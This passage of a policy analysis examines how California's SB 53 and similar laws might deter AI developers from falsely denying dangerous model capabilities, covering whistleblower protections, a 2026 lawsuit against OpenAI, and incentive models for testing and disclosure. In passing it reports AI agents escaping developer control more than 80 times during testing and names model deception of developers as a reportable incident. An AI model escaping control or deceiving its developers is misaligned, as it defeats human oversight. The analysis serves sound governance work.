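A penalty does little if nobody finds out that a denial was false. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, criticizes the law for having no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The state therefore depends heavily on accidents and employees to expose false denials.

Accidents may not help much, because developers may not have to report them. Arnold and Llerena argue that even the break-in at Hugging Face may not have been reportable under California, New York or Illinois law. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth requires the model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

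Reports from employees are more promising. Because a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is now illegal, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports one to the government with reasonable cause to believe the report. LawAI considers this the first time employees have been able to correct their companies' claims about safety frameworks in this way, although only to the authorities. Staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that a danger to more than 50 people is too hard to establish. An employee who reports a false finding mostly avoids this problem, because the report is about a broken law rather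 than the size of the danger.

Suppose ten employees have seen a test result that contradicts the developer's denial, each independently has a 3% chance of reporting it, and any report would expose the denial. Combined with the usual 20% chance of exposure, this raises the total to about 41%, enough to make the developer admit the capability. If managers let only three people see the result, the total is about 27%, and the developer still denies it. A developer that wants to lie therefore has a reason to keep its testing team small.

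The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat. Under SB 53, once a protected safety employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Contractors and outside evaluators get no such protection, though some of them are among the people most likely to see a dangerous result. LawAI notes that companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

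### California's case against OpenAI

The most important enforcement action so far is a lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under close monitoring in secure environments, even as it broke its own internal policies. Its title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The unfair-competition law covers business practices in general, so the state doesn't have to show that the case meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

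California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, along with court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

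The state's case against OpenAI is about safeguards more than false denials. The state argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, based partly on the company's own statements. It says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and it cites the company's admission to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that admissions end up in lawsuits against the companies that make them.

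But silence didn't protect OpenAI either. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office blamed the company for the public's incomplete knowledge of the problem, because it failed to answer detailed questions. The lesson other developers take from the case will probably depend on whether the court gives OpenAI any credit for what it disclosed.

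Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. Because the suit targets all five companies regardless of how candid each has been, it gives none of them a reason to disclose more.

### Why wishful judgment is hard to punish

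Suppose a model needs 50 points on a test to cross a threshold, and it scores 53, then 51, then 48. The developer's team finds a plausible fault in each of the first two runs, accepts the third and, without lying, reports that the model is below the threshold. To penalize the developer under SB 53, the state would have to convince a court that the report was misleading and that the exception didn't cover it. The developer could call experts to testify that they would have done the same.

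The good-faith exception therefore protects many false denials in the grey zone, but removing it would penalize honest developers for mistakes that nobody could have avoided. A negligence standard like the EU's is a reasonable compromise, since the regulator has to show only that a careful developer would have reached a different conclusion. But even a careful assessor may not reach a single answer. METR, for example, produced three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

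Records would make these cases easier to prove. A law could require a developer to choose its passing score before testing, log every run, and explain in writing why it discarded any run. In the example, an investigator would see from these records that the team had looked for faults only in the results it disliked.

### When penalties teach developers not to look

If the law punishes a developer for misreporting what it knows, the developer can protect itself by testing less, because it can't lie about a result it doesn't have.

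Economists have studied this problem in ordinary markets. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) considered a seller who can test a product without buyers knowing whether they did. If the law doesn't require disclosure, buyers treat silence as bad news, because a seller with a good result would have published it. The seller therefore tests and publishes. If the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have, buyers can infer that a silent seller who obeys the law hasn't tested. Buyers then no longer assume the worst, so the seller may prefer not to test.

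Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) examines sellers who must pay to learn about what they sell. A duty to disclose makes investigating worth less to these sellers, because they can no longer use good results and hide bad ones.

The worked example shows how strong the effect could be for an AI developer. Suppose q has risen to 0.4, so a developer that finds the dangerous ability will admit it, at a cost of $180 million. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, so testing costs it 0.5 × 180 = $90 million on average. If it doesn't test, it can truthfully report that it has no evidence of the ability. Suppose it loses only $100 million if somebody else discovers the ability later, because it told no deliberate lie. Not testing then costs 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = $20 million on average, which is $70 million less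 than testing. When q was 0.2 and the developer would have lied about a bad result, not testing saved it only $40 million, so better detection of lies has strengthened the incentive not to test.

The usual answer is to require testing and penalize developers that don't do it. Skipping a test is much easier to prove than lying about one, because an inspector can ask for the results. If the regulator caught 90% of developers that skipped the test, it would take a penalty of about $78 million to cancel the $70 million saving, far more than California's maximum of $1 million.

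The law must also state how thoroughly developers have to test, or a quick, weak test would satisfy it. A standard could specify the tests, the number of attempts, and whether the developer must first train the model not to refuse. Schwab, in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, also wants outsiders to repeat developers' capability tests to check that the results aren't cherry-picked. She would bar confidentiality agreements that keep such findings from regulators. A duty to test would help with wishful judgment too, because prosecutors could prove that a team skipped a required test even if they couldn't prove what it believed. But the standard would need frequent updates, since developers would have little reason to look for dangers it didn't cover.

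Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies report some information anonymously and in aggregate, so that a company that looks for problems doesn't suffer for finding them. However, few frontier developers could stay anonymous for long.

Very heavy penalties can instead lead developers to concede abilities their models probably lack. If F were $10 billion and q were 0.4, a developer that thought its model had only a 5% chance of having the ability would concede, because a denial would cost 0.05 × 0.4 × $10 billion = $200 million on average. That may be the right outcome for the worst possible harms. For lesser harms, developers would put expensive safeguards on many harmless models, and the public would learn very little from their concessions.

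### The measures in combination

In the worked example, no single cost-cutting measure in the table below is enough, but some combinations are. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Change to the example | Cost of conceding | Average cost of a false denial | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 100 | Deny |
| q rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 180 | 200 | Concede |
| Rivals concede, and developers share safeguards | 85 | 100 | Concede |
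| Rivals concede, with a safe harbor | 80 | 100 | Concede |
| Shared safeguards and a safe harbor | 125 | 100 | Deny |
| All three measures | 55 | 100 | Concede |
| All three, but the safe harbor also halves F | 55 | 50 | Deny |

The last row shows that a safe harbor can undo the other measures if it also protects developers that first made a false denial.

Four of the rows also assume that rivals concede, which a symmetric requirement encourages but can't guarantee. Take the combination of that requirement with shared safeguards. If rivals deny, a developer that concedes alone still loses $100 million to delay and lost business, and conceding costs 15 + 100 + 30 + 10 = $155 million. It does better to deny. There are therefore two stable outcomes, even with q still at 0.2:

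- **Every developer concedes.** Each pays $85 million, and switching to a false denial would cost it $100 million.
- **Every developer denies.** Each pays $100 million on average, and conceding alone would cost it $155 million.

Developers could all keep denying that their models have dangerous capabilities, even though every company would be better off if they all admitted it. A developer would admit it only if it thought the chance of its rivals doing so was above about 79%. Adding a well-designed safe harbor lowers that threshold to about 36%.

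Better detection can remove the bad outcome. With the symmetric requirement and shared safeguards, a q above 0.31 makes a false denial cost more than $155 million, so a developer concedes even if it expects to be alone. Without those measures, q would have to exceed 0.36. The increase in q might only need to be temporary, because once every developer concedes, a false denial costs more than a concession even at the original q of 0.2. A few years of intensive inspection could therefore move the industry to the outcome where every developer concedes, provided that developers didn't expect their rivals to start denying again when the inspections eased.

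### Which results depend on the invented numbers

Which combinations are sufficient depends on the numbers. If the cost of delay and lost business fell only to $50 million when rivals conceded, instead of $30 million, conceding with shared safeguards would cost $105 million and the developer would deny. The exact chances of exposure, and the success of a safe harbor combined with a symmetric requirement, depend just as much on the numbers.

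Other results follow from how admitting a dangerous capability compares with falsely denying it. Reductions in the different losses from admitting add up, so measures that fail separately can succeed together. Any measure that softens the punishment for a false denial makes lying more attractive, whatever the amounts. If a developer would lose more by falsely denying than by admitting alongside its rivals, but less than by admitting alone, the industry has two stable outcomes, one where all developers admit and one where all falsely deny.

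A low chance of exposure also weakens every penalty. At the 5% chance assumed for the grey zone, the developer would deny even with all three measures in place. F would have to exceed $1.1 billion to change the developer's answer, or $3.6 billion if nobody had reduced the cost of conceding.
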